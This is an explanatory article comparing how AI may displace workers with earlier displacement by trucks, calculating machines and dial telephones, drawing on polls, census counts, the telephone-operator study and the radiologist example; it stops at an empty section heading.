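# How job displacement by AI compares with earlier technological displacement

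## What it means for a technology to displace workers

Technological displacement is the loss of a worker's job, or of the tasks that made it up, to a machine or program. It has happened to farm hands, weavers, typists and telephone operators. Total employment recovered each time, but often the displaced workers did not return to work. Economists use a separate term, technological unemployment, for lasting joblessness across an economy that occurs because machines replace labour faster than people find other work. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), no new technology has ever spread fast enough to cause this on a large scale.

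Artificial intelligence can now do much knowledge work, or work done mainly with information, such as law, accounting, programming and customer support. Many people expect AI to be harder on workers than earlier machines were. They point out that it affects a large share of office and professional jobs at once, that the people it displaces may need many new skills to find comparable work, and that robots may take over the physical jobs they would otherwise fall back on.

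### What people expect

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 70% of American adults polled on 19–23 March 2026 thought advances in AI would probably decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", up from 56% in April 2025. Only 7% expected an increase. White-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%) were almost equally likely to expect a decrease, so people may not be thinking only of office software. Opinions differed more by age, with 81% of adults born from 1997 on expecting fewer opportunities, against 57% of those born before 1946.

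Respondents were much less worried about their own jobs. Of those with jobs, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in 2023. The two answers need not conflict, since someone can expect firms to hire fewer people and still reasonably expect to keep their current job.

Other pollsters get similar results with different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in late June how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country "over the next 20 years", and 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, also found pessimism across 37 countries.

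Some surveys instead ask for a probability, and the results look more precise than they are. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. But 53% of the non-users put their own risk below 5%, so a worried minority accounts for most of that group's average.

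Other surveys make the 20% hard to take literally. The Economist reported in May 2026 that the average American saw a 22% chance of losing their job within five years, from any cause, which was higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The magazine does not name the survey. The University of Michigan asks consumers about the same five-year span, but its question also covers the respondent's husband or wife, judging by the wording quoted in Noahpinion (2013), an economics blog. Respondents to the New York Fed's survey put the chance of losing their job within twelve months at 13.8% in August 2026. If everyone faced that risk anew each year, it would compound to about 52% over five years. People are plainly not doing this arithmetic, so the changes from year to year are better evidence than the levels.

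Even changes in the Michigan figure are poor forecasts. Justin Fox, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, observed in January 2026 that the figure has tended to peak just as employment hits bottom and begins to improve. Fox found it unusual that pessimism had risen this time after several good years for workers, and that college graduates had become the most worried group, which had happened for a sustained period only once before, after the dot-com crash.

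Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI comes partly from using it and partly from the people selling it. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a study of Gallup survey data, Makridis found that employees who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job will disappear within five years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10–20%. Some of these warnings have since softened. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, as the writer Cal Newport reported.

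Economists are less sure than either group. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked its panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

### An old fear

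Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago, traces the worry that machines will displace workers back to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine. The account of his talk in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* then moves to John Maynard Keynes in 1930 and John F. Kennedy, who raised the same worry when he won the Democratic nomination in 1960. Between 1589 and 1930, English textile workers smashed power looms and farm labourers smashed threshing machines.

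Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, but he thought such unemployment would be temporary. He believed no country could look forward "without a dread" to the age of leisure and abundance that would follow. The warning was blunter in 1978, when the BBC science programme *Horizon* devoted an episode to the microprocessor. According to its listing, the technology would bring driverless tractors and warehouses without staff, but would eliminate "millions of jobs". The listing ended with the question of why nobody was talking about this.

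For four centuries, people have warned that new technology would put workers out of jobs, and mass unemployment has not followed. This is a reason to doubt the same warning about AI, but a weak one by itself. The earlier warnings were sometimes right about particular groups of workers, such as knitters or weavers. The pattern will also continue only as long as its causes do, so it matters what they were.

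### Tasks, prices and new work

A job consists of several tasks. A bookkeeper enters figures, reconciles accounts, chases missing receipts and explains the results to a client. A machine usually takes over some of these tasks and leaves the rest to the worker.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worked out the consequences of automation in a 2019 paper, which Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* summarises. Automation first has a displacement effect, moving tasks from people to machines so that the same output needs less labour. A productivity effect counters this, because output becomes cheaper and buyers want more of it, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The third element is new work, meaning tasks and job titles that did not exist before and in which people still have an advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo found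 that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

Demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on whether the productivity effect and the new work together outweigh the displacement.

How many workers a technology displaces can depend heavily on buyers, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each prepare 10 sets of accounts a month and charge $500 a set, so each earns $5,000. A program then does half the work on each set, so each bookkeeper can finish 20 sets a month. For simplicity, assume that the program costs almost nothing, that pay stays the same, and that competition pushes the price down to $250 a set.

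| | Before the program | Demand barely responds | Demand responds strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per set | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Sets ordered per month | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Sets per bookkeeper | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bookkeepers employed | 100 | 60 | 150 |

The same bookkeeping program can cut jobs or add them, depending on how much demand grows. If most firms already buy all the accounts they need, 40 bookkeepers lose their jobs. If thousands of small shops that could never afford accounts at $500 can afford them at $250, the trade hires 50 more bookkeepers. Because the program doubles each bookkeeper's output, employment stays the same if orders also double, to 2,000.

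Economists measure the buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Under the assumptions above, employment changes in proportion to A^(ε − 1), where A is output per worker. Better machines therefore add jobs in the trade if ε is above 1 and remove them if it is below 1.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If the firms keep the saving as profit and leave the price at $500, orders stay at 1,000 and only 50 bookkeepers keep their jobs. The formula also works only while people still do part of each set of accounts. Once a program does all of it, orders can rise a hundredfold without the firms hiring anyone.

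Bank tellers are the best-known real case. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Combining these changes gives a fall of about 7% in urban teller jobs, compared with 35% if the number of branches had stayed the same.

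Automation can also displace workers while saving very little. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "so-so automation" and give the example of self-checkout tills, which mostly shift the cashier's work to the customer. Groceries don't get cheaper, so shoppers have no extra money to spend and nothing offsets the lost jobs.

AI can lower pay in an occupation even if the occupation keeps all its workers. David Autor, an MIT economist who studies how technology changes the value of skills, argues that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Expertise earns less if AI simplifies the expert part of a job, because more people can then do the job, but it can become worth more if AI supports that part.

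### Why the total can recover when the workers do not

The amount of work in an economy can change, so a task done by a machine need not leave one fewer for people. Economists call the assumption that the amount is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. In the bookkeeping example, when demand barely responds, clients' monthly spending on accounts falls from $500,000 to $300,000. The $200,000 they save equals what the 40 displaced bookkeepers used to earn. If the clients spend it on restaurant meals, building work or physiotherapy, it can pay for 40 jobs elsewhere.

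The money supports 40 jobs only if it ends up paying for people's work, and it will pay for less of that work if machines also produce whatever the clients buy next. Americans seem to suspect something similar. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on a survey of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026 who, on the whole, expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs. This belief is coherent and does not depend on the lump-of-labour error.

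Even if all 40 new jobs appear, they may be in another city, require a physiotherapist's licence, or go to people just out of school. Total employment would then be back where it began, with the bookkeepers still out of work or working for much less. American farming shows how this can happen across a whole country. Farms employed about 41% of the workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000. The economy absorbed the farm workers "and their descendants", in Quartz's phrase, but a daughter's office job in 1950 did little for a father who had lost his place on a farm in 1930.

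The unemployment rate can miss such losses because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Hurst points to about two million American men who left the workforce over the past 25 years as manufacturing shrank. No single recession caused this, and neighbouring industries could not hire them.

Losses of that size may also attract less help than a catastrophe would. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, Ezra Klein argues that a country might cope better with 80 million displaced workers than with 8 million, because mass unemployment would force governments to act, as the pandemic did. He cites competition from China as a precedent. By the best estimates, it eliminated around two million American jobs. That is a small number in a country where employers hire about five million people every month, but the losses devastated particular towns, and the federal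 government did very little for them.

### Four questions for comparing technologies

Hurst proposes four questions to ask of any new machine. They are useful because they separate things that the word "disruption" runs together.

The first question is whether the technology replaces workers or assists them, which economists call automation and augmentation. In his blog Conversable Economist (2026), the economist Timothy Taylor contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom automatic exchanges replaced, with his own work as an editor, which the internet improved by making it easy to look up every article an author cites. AI is hard to classify because it may shift from assisting workers to replacing them. A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct this year may need no correction in a few years.

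If the machine does replace people, the second question is how much of their skill is still useful and paid for in another occupation. Hurst argues that farmers displaced by the tractor could go into factories because the skill gap was fairly small and the factories were hiring at the time.

Third, displaced workers who could do a job in a growing industry may still be unable to take it because they cannot sell a house, pay for a course or go two years without a wage.

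The fourth question is how fast the change comes, which affects the answers to the others. If the ages of the 100 bookkeepers are evenly spread over a forty-year career, two or three retire each year. If the program spreads slowly, firms can stop hiring, and the trade shrinks to 60 people in 16 years without layoffs. The harm falls on the young people who would have joined it. If the program spreads in two years, only five bookkeepers have retired by then, and 35 others lose their jobs mid-career.

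## What happened to workers when horses, hand calculation and manual switchboards were replaced

Hurst's four questions are easier to judge against real cases. In the United States, cars and trucks replaced working horses, machines took over arithmetic that people had done by hand, and dial telephones replaced most of the operators who connected local calls. For horses and arithmetic, the evidence is mainly census counts, which show how many people held an occupation in a given year but not what became of those who left it. For telephone operators, two economists traced individual women from one census to the next.

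### Horses, wagons and trucks

Horses moved goods and people in cities and pulled ploughs on farms. Chicago's Bureau of Streets counted 77,147 horses in 1907, according to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*. US farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, close to the peak, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). That number fell to 14.5 million by 1940, 7.8 million by 1950 and under 3.4 million by 1958. Some writers now treat this decline as a warning about human workers.

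Farm horses were replaced slowly because tractors were not profitable everywhere. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half, but a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford one. In 1956 about a third of American farms still worked a horse or mule on at least one day of the year, though most of those did so on fewer than ten days. The change was faster on the roads, where the number of motor vehicles in the country rose from 8,000 in 1900 to more than 9 million in 1920, according to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm equipment.

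Several trades depended on the horse. Teamsters drove the wagons, blacksmiths shod the animals and mended ironwork, and factories and small shops made carriages and harness. The figures below, in thousands of workers, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. The count of blacksmiths includes forgemen, who shaped hot metal in factories.

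| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | 441 | 412 | 120 | 31 | 23 |
| Blacksmiths and forgemen | 238 | 209 | 136 | 99 | 60 |
| Bus, taxi and truck drivers | 46 | 285 | 972 | 1,515 | 1,808 |

Most of the decline in teamsters' jobs came in the 1920s, when seven in ten disappeared. Retirement alone cannot explain such a fast decline. If the 412,000 teamsters of 1920 had been spread evenly over forty-year careers, about 103,000 would have retired by 1930, leaving 309,000. The 1930 census counted 120,000. On that assumption, at least 189,000 people left the trade before retirement age.

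Many teamsters probably became truck drivers. The number of bus, taxi and truck drivers rose by 687,000 in the same decade, and a teamster already knew the streets, the customers and how to load goods so that nothing shifted. Often the dairy or haulage firm that employed him was buying the trucks. He had to learn to drive, which takes weeks, but he could still use most of what he knew. Some of the new drivers were young men who had never driven horses, and the census counts do not show how many teamsters made the switch.

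Customers still wanted their goods moved after trucks replaced horses, so the teamster's service survived, but nobody needed a harness for a truck. *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occupations*, a table on Chest of Books apparently from the 1900 census, lists 40,101 harness and saddle makers and repairers. Other leather trades offered them little room. The number of shoemakers and repairers outside factories fell from 102,000 in 1900 to 68,000 in 1940. Upholstery grew from 20,000 workers in 1910 to 42,000 in 1930, and someone who could cut and stitch leather might have managed the work. But the 22,000 extra places could not have held all the harness makers, who also had to compete for them with upholsterers' apprentices.

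The U.S. carriage industry had 77,882 wage earners in 1904, 69,928 in 1909, 52,391 in 1914 and 24,682 in 1919, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922). More than half of the jobs that remained in 1914 were gone five years later. Part of the fall came from reclassification. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Carriage and Wagon Industry* explains that many carriage firms had turned wholly or partly to making automobiles, and the Bureau then counted them in the automobile industry. Some workers who had built wooden bodies for buggies may have gone on to build them for cars at the same firm.

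Carriage workers' prospects also depended on their state. Between 1904 and 1909 the carriage workforce shrank by 62% in Connecticut and grew by 14% in Illinois. Cars cannot fully explain the gap, since Illinois had them too. Rhode Island, next door to Connecticut, was also adding carriage workers, but it employed only 238 in 1909, too few to have absorbed most of the roughly 900 that Connecticut had lost in five years.

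Blacksmiths declined more slowly than teamsters. Farms kept horses for decades, and a smith who could mend a wagon could often learn to mend a tractor. Shoeing was still a large part of the business, according to Farm Collector's *Change Comes to the Blacksmith Shop*, which reprints a 1918 trade magazine's account of how some smiths were coping. Many others were content to carry on as before. Those who wanted formal training could find it at places such as the automobile school that the Young Men's Christian Association opened in Boston in 1903, which drew more than 250 students at the start, according to HistoryNet. Women could attend the lectures but not the practical classes. By 1940 the census counted 448,000 car mechanics, over four times the number of blacksmiths and forgemen.

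McKinsey, a management consultancy, estimates that the car created 6.9 million more American jobs than it destroyed between 1910 and 1950. The total includes jobs making cars and parts, and jobs that cars made possible or that relied on them, such as those in haulage, repair, fuel and roadside trade. In McKinsey's account, growth in car making began with the price. A Model T cost $950 in 1909 and $440 in 1915, and so many more people bought one that employment in car making rose sharply even as each car took less labour. This is the bookkeeping example in the case where demand responds strongly to price.

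A narrower count gives a net gain of about 2.4 million jobs, compared with 6.9 million. In 1950 the census found 1.8 million bus, taxi and truck drivers, 693,000 car mechanics, 253,000 attendants at petrol stations and car parks, and 371,000 machine operators and similar workers in vehicle factories, or about 3.1 million people in total. Subtracting the 46,000 who were already driving in 1910 and roughly 640,000 jobs lost among teamsters, blacksmiths and carriage workers leaves the 2.4 million. This is too low because it leaves out car dealers, road builders and oil workers, among others. But most of the 6.9 million depends on how closely a job must be tied to cars to count.

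The American labour force grew by 21.7 million between 1910 and 1950, so McKinsey is crediting the car with nearly a third of the growth. Most of those people would have found other work in a country without cars. A waitress at a highway diner, for example, might have served railway passengers instead. Any estimate of this kind has the same problem. McKinsey also sells advice to companies that adopt new technology, which is a reason to examine its method closely but not to reject the result. The car very likely created far more work than it removed, but the size of the gain is a guess, and the estimate doesn't show whether harness makers got any of the jobs.

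### Arithmetic by hand, by machine and by spreadsheet

A "computer" was originally a person who calculated for a living. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed rooms full of computers, many of them women, who worked through long calculations in small steps and checked one another's results. The electronic computer ended the occupation within a generation. ENIAC, which the US Army commissioned during the Second World War, could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about thirty seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed around twenty hours.

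Some human computers moved to the new machines. The Army chose six of them to program ENIAC, and Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of human computers at a laboratory that later joined NASA, learned programming and taught it to her staff. They already knew the mathematics of the problems, which the machine could not supply. These are famous cases, however, and a poor guide to what happened to other human computers.

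The change took longer in offices. In 1887 Dorr Felt patented the comptometer, a desk machine that added as the operator pressed its keys. Other adding machines followed, and firms bought them in large numbers. Yet the number of bookkeepers and cashiers counted in the census more than tripled, from 232,000 in 1900 to 738,000 in 1930, while the labour force grew by about two-thirds.

Adding columns was only one of a bookkeeper's tasks, so adding machines made bookkeeping cheaper without replacing bookkeepers, and firms wanted more of it. Demand also rose because companies were growing larger and because the federal income tax, which began in 1913, obliged them to keep better records. The adding machine did not prevent the growth in bookkeeping, but it is hard to say how much of that growth it caused.

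The machines also created a new occupation. Firms hired trained comptometer operators, often young women from special schools, solely to calculate. The Census Bureau's wider group of office machine operators, which includes people who ran calculating and punched-card machines, grew from 150,000 in 1950 to 571,000 in 1970. Comptometer operators were doing new work, as economists use the term, but electronic computers took over payrolls and ledgers from the 1950s onwards, and the skill of running a comptometer at speed lost its value.

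Pocket calculators, which became common in the 1970s, mostly replaced other tools, including slide rules, printed tables of logarithms and many desk adding machines. Human computers had already lost their work to electronic computers. Calculators could not replace bookkeepers, because they could not store a ledger, sort invoices or detect a duplicate charge from a supplier. Engineers, shopkeepers and accountants used them to speed up the arithmetic in jobs that otherwise stayed the same. Calculators probably did hurt the remaining comptometer operators, because firms had little reason to pay a specialist when any clerk could do the arithmetic. This illustrates Autor's point that a tool that simplifies the expert part of a job lets more people do it.

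The spreadsheet took over more of the bookkeeper's work. VisiCalc, which went on sale in 1979, recalculated a whole page when the user changed one number. Before that, a new assumption about sales could mean redoing a budget by hand. Clerks lost much of this work, and managers began asking for budgets under ten different assumptions instead of one.

According to an estimate reposted by Job Market Monitor (2018), computers eliminated about 3.5 million American jobs between 1980 and 2015 and created more than 19 million. The lost jobs included several hundred thousand held by bookkeepers, auditing clerks, secretaries and typists. McKinsey's *Five lessons from history on AI, automation, and employment* puts the net gain from the personal computer at 15.8 million jobs and notes that most of the jobs a technology creates are outside the industry that makes it. The doubts about the car estimate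 apply here too. For example, the gains include online retail sales jobs, some of which replaced jobs in shops.

Meanwhile, accounting grew. The census counted 23,000 accountants and auditors in 1900, 192,000 in 1930 and 712,000 in 1970, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.4 million by the early 2020s. This growth may have made up for the loss of clerks' jobs in total, and it shows that demand for people who understand money continued after the spreadsheet. But it does not show that the displaced clerks filled the new jobs. Accountants usually need a degree, and a young graduate was better placed to be hired as a financial analyst than a clerk of fifty who had spent thirty years posting entries.

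### The telephone operators

Of the three cases, only telephone operators have evidence on individual workers. To connect a call, an operator plugged a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. The work was fast and hard to expand, because every existing subscriber might want to call each new one. By 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and nearly all its operators were women, most of them young, white and American-born. About 4% of working women in that group were operators at any given time. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

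Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. Inventors built a working automatic system in the early 1890s, but AT&T began recommending it to its regional companies only in 1917, as the cost of running ever larger manual exchanges rose. A company prepared for two or three years, then switched an exchange over in a few minutes. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978.

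Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared similar towns that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. If young women's employment fell in Lawrence after 1924 but not in Lowell, the dial would be a likely cause.

The economists searched AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of such changes, and matched them to the censuses of 1910 to 1940. They concentrated on 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. Of these, 261 switched by 1940. The calculation, in simplified form, was:

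outcome = β × (town already on dial) + town effect + year effect + controls

The outcome might be the share of women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs. The town effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes common to all towns, such as the Depression. β measures the remaining change that came with the switch to dial telephones.

This comparison works only if the towns would otherwise have followed similar trends. AT&T may have automated booming towns first, where displaced women could easily find other work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that population explained the timing of automation far better than anything else, so they allowed large and small towns to follow different trends. Employment had not been rising faster in towns that were about to automate, and adding forecasts of local job growth to the analysis did not change the results.

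The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a town switched to dial telephones, and it stayed down. This drop barely shows up in the national count of operators across all industries, which fell from 249,000 in 1930 to 214,000 in 1940, then rose to 375,000 in 1950 and 420,000 in 1970 as the network grew and offices ran their own switchboards. Dialing had replaced operators on local calls, but long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed them, and the operators who handled these calls were usually older and more experienced.

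#### Young women who came later

Among women who reached working age after the change, the loss of operator jobs had no visible effect on employment. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.03 percentage points in the share of women aged 16 to 25 in work, from an average of about 40%, with a standard error of 0.43. The share of this group working as operators fell by only 0.66 points. If none of those jobs had been replaced, employment would have fallen by the same amount, which is 1.6 standard errors from the estimate. That is unlikely, but the usual statistical test does not rule it out.

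Growth in other occupations makes it more believable that other work replaced the lost operator jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.52. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the economists report that women aged 19 to 22 found work at similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying jobs.

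The reasons for the recovery are less certain, and Feigenbaum and Gross tested several. They found no sign that young women had accepted lower wages, although their data could have missed a change of up to 10%. The women did not push other workers out of secretarial or restaurant jobs. Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain the recovery, because AT&T generally raised its rates after switching to dialling. Dialling also saved businesses little time, less than an hour and a half a year per telephone by the economists' calculation.

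The dial therefore looks a lot like the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Johnson describe, which removes jobs without making anything much cheaper. Yet other employers hired the women. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers had already wanted stenographers (people who took dictation in shorthand) but could not compete with the telephone company for young women. That is a guess, but it fits where the new jobs appeared.

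Employment did fall after the switch to dial in towns where the Depression hit hardest, and the adjustment was weaker in manufacturing towns, where most of the jobs were for men. New work appeared when nearby employers had reason to expand and were willing to hire the kind of women who would have become operators. Employers also favoured these women over others. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and a Black woman looking for office work in 1930 would have met the same refusal from many other employers.

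#### Women who already had the job

To learn what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women ten years later. Most had married and changed their surnames, so the usual ways of matching census records did not work. The economists instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people link records of their own ancestors, to follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator, where possible, with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, and then compared towns that had replaced manual switchboards with towns that had not.

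After ten years, women who had been operators in towns that switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in towns that had not switched. This is a large effect, because many operators would have left anyway. Having been an operator normally made a woman more likely to be one ten years later, and the switch to dial removed about a third of that difference. Operators in towns that switched were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. This drop in employment was about 7 points for those who were 26 or older when the census first recorded them as operators, and smaller and less certain for younger operators.

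Operators who stayed in work after their switchboards were replaced were 10 percentage points more likely than operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paying occupation than before, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less. Few found other jobs in the telephone business. Some moved away, especially the older ones, although few people at the time expected a woman to have a career or to move for one.

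In a smaller survey from the time, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor asked 78 displaced operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices and factories. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed in between and earned less than before. The telephone companies had made some effort to place the operators by asking local businesses for help.

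Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the gap between the generations to how much each had invested in the job. A thirty-year-old operator had spent years learning the switchboard and the company's ways, and that knowledge became worthless overnight when her exchange switched to dial. A fifteen-year-old had no such investment to lose and could take a typing course instead. The averages also understate the harm to operators who meant to stay, because they include many women who would have left to marry within a year or two and lost little.

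### How the changes were alike

In all three cases the machine took over a narrow set of tasks. The truck replaced the horse but still needed a driver, the comptometer added columns but people still had to choose what to add, and the dial connected only local calls. This left related work that only people could do, such as driving, accounting and typing. The electronic computer and the spreadsheet took over a wider range of tasks and hurt clerks more than the adding machine had.

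The changes took decades. Farms were still giving up their horses almost forty years after their numbers peaked, the spreadsheet came ninety years after the adding machine, and dial service took six decades to cover AT&T's network. The changes were harsher for the people affected than they appear in national figures. Seven in ten teamster jobs disappeared in a single decade, and an operator could lose her job on the night her town switched to dial. The slow spread helped mainly because the changes reached different parts of the country at different times, so displaced workers could look for jobs in towns and trades that were still hiring.

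Employment seems to have recovered mainly through people who entered the workforce later. The telephone study shows this directly, but for horses and bookkeeping it is an inference from the counts. Teamsters are a likely exception, because truck driving was so similar to their old work. Being young when the machine arrived did not protect people for life. A girl who became a typist in 1930 because the switchboard was closed to her could have stayed in that job until she retired in the 1970s, but a woman who started typing in 1970 was still in mid-career when the personal computer arrived.

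## The case that AI will follow the earlier pattern

Economists who expect AI to follow the earlier pattern think it will take over some tasks and ruin some occupations while most adults go on working for pay, as happened with trucks, dial telephones and spreadsheets. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, far below Amodei's 10–20%. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, sees the pressing question about the shock as "how painful is it going to be?", according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

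On 28 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal published a debate between Gimbel, Autor and Anton Korinek, an economist who thinks machines could take the new jobs too (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). The newspaper also asked 16 economists for forecasts. One of them, Chandar, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that everyone expected AI to raise productivity. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, two expected a gain and five a loss. The five included Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose work on automation and new tasks is the source of much of the optimists' theory.

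In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. The Economist relies more on history. In the middle of the twentieth century, American jobs sometimes shifted between industries or occupations at more than double today's rate, and many people remember those years for rising wages.

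### Jobs are bundles of tasks

"AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job," write the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Employers pay for whole jobs, so AI's effect on an occupation depends partly on how much it costs to separate the automated task from the others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by the same economists, calls a job a weak bundle if this is cheap and a strong bundle if it is expensive.

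The bookkeeper in the earlier example spends about 16 hours on each set of accounts, including 8 hours of data entry. If a program can do the data entry and checking its work takes one hour, the program saves 7 hours. But she may also learn the client's business by entering the figures, which is how she notices an odd payment. If she now needs 6 hours of reading to learn the same things, the program saves only one hour, and the firm has little reason to change her job.

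Garicano's essay *The task is not the job*, in his newsletter Silicon Continent, uses travel agents as an example. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of their work, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who stayed moved into planning and luxury travel. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

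Accountants fared better. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated a 94% probability that computers would automate their occupation. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow another 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls 6%. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from a clerk's job, whereas an accountant also applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and is legally responsible for it.

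Some bundles of tasks stay together because nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. Wu studied a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognise what customers were not saying openly and to stop disputes from ending up on social media. A senior manager said that switching between AI and people would take too much coordination. Other bundles stay together because one task improves another, as when a doctor reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Others stay together because clients and regulators want a person to blame for mistakes.

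Garicano adds that part of a manager's work is to exercise authority. A building contract may set a delivery date without settling who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and the loser is more likely to accept the decision if whoever made it can be sued or fired. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this authority, but courts, licensing bodies and company registries have no arrangements for it yet.

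### What happened to radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have become the standard example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years after the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to the health economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruitment site counted 7,469 openings in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology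 employment from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. But besides reading images, radiologists consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton said his prediction had been only about image analysis.

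AI has also given radiologists more work. It made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which helped raise radiology caseloads by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Programs that detect abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone has to identify the false detections, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

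Radiologists are a poor guide to other occupations, however. Americans were ageing and more of them had health insurance, so demand for scans would have grown even without AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists need five or six years of specialist training after medical school, so their number cannot rise quickly when hospitals want more. The 10% growth may reflect the number of training places more than demand.

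Translators and call-centre workers have no such protection. The radiologists' experience is good evidence that a job won't necessarily disappear just because AI can do the task, but it doesn't show how long a job lasts when customers can legally buy the machine's work alone. Herpfer thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but he makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every part of the job.

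### Firms can redraw the bundle

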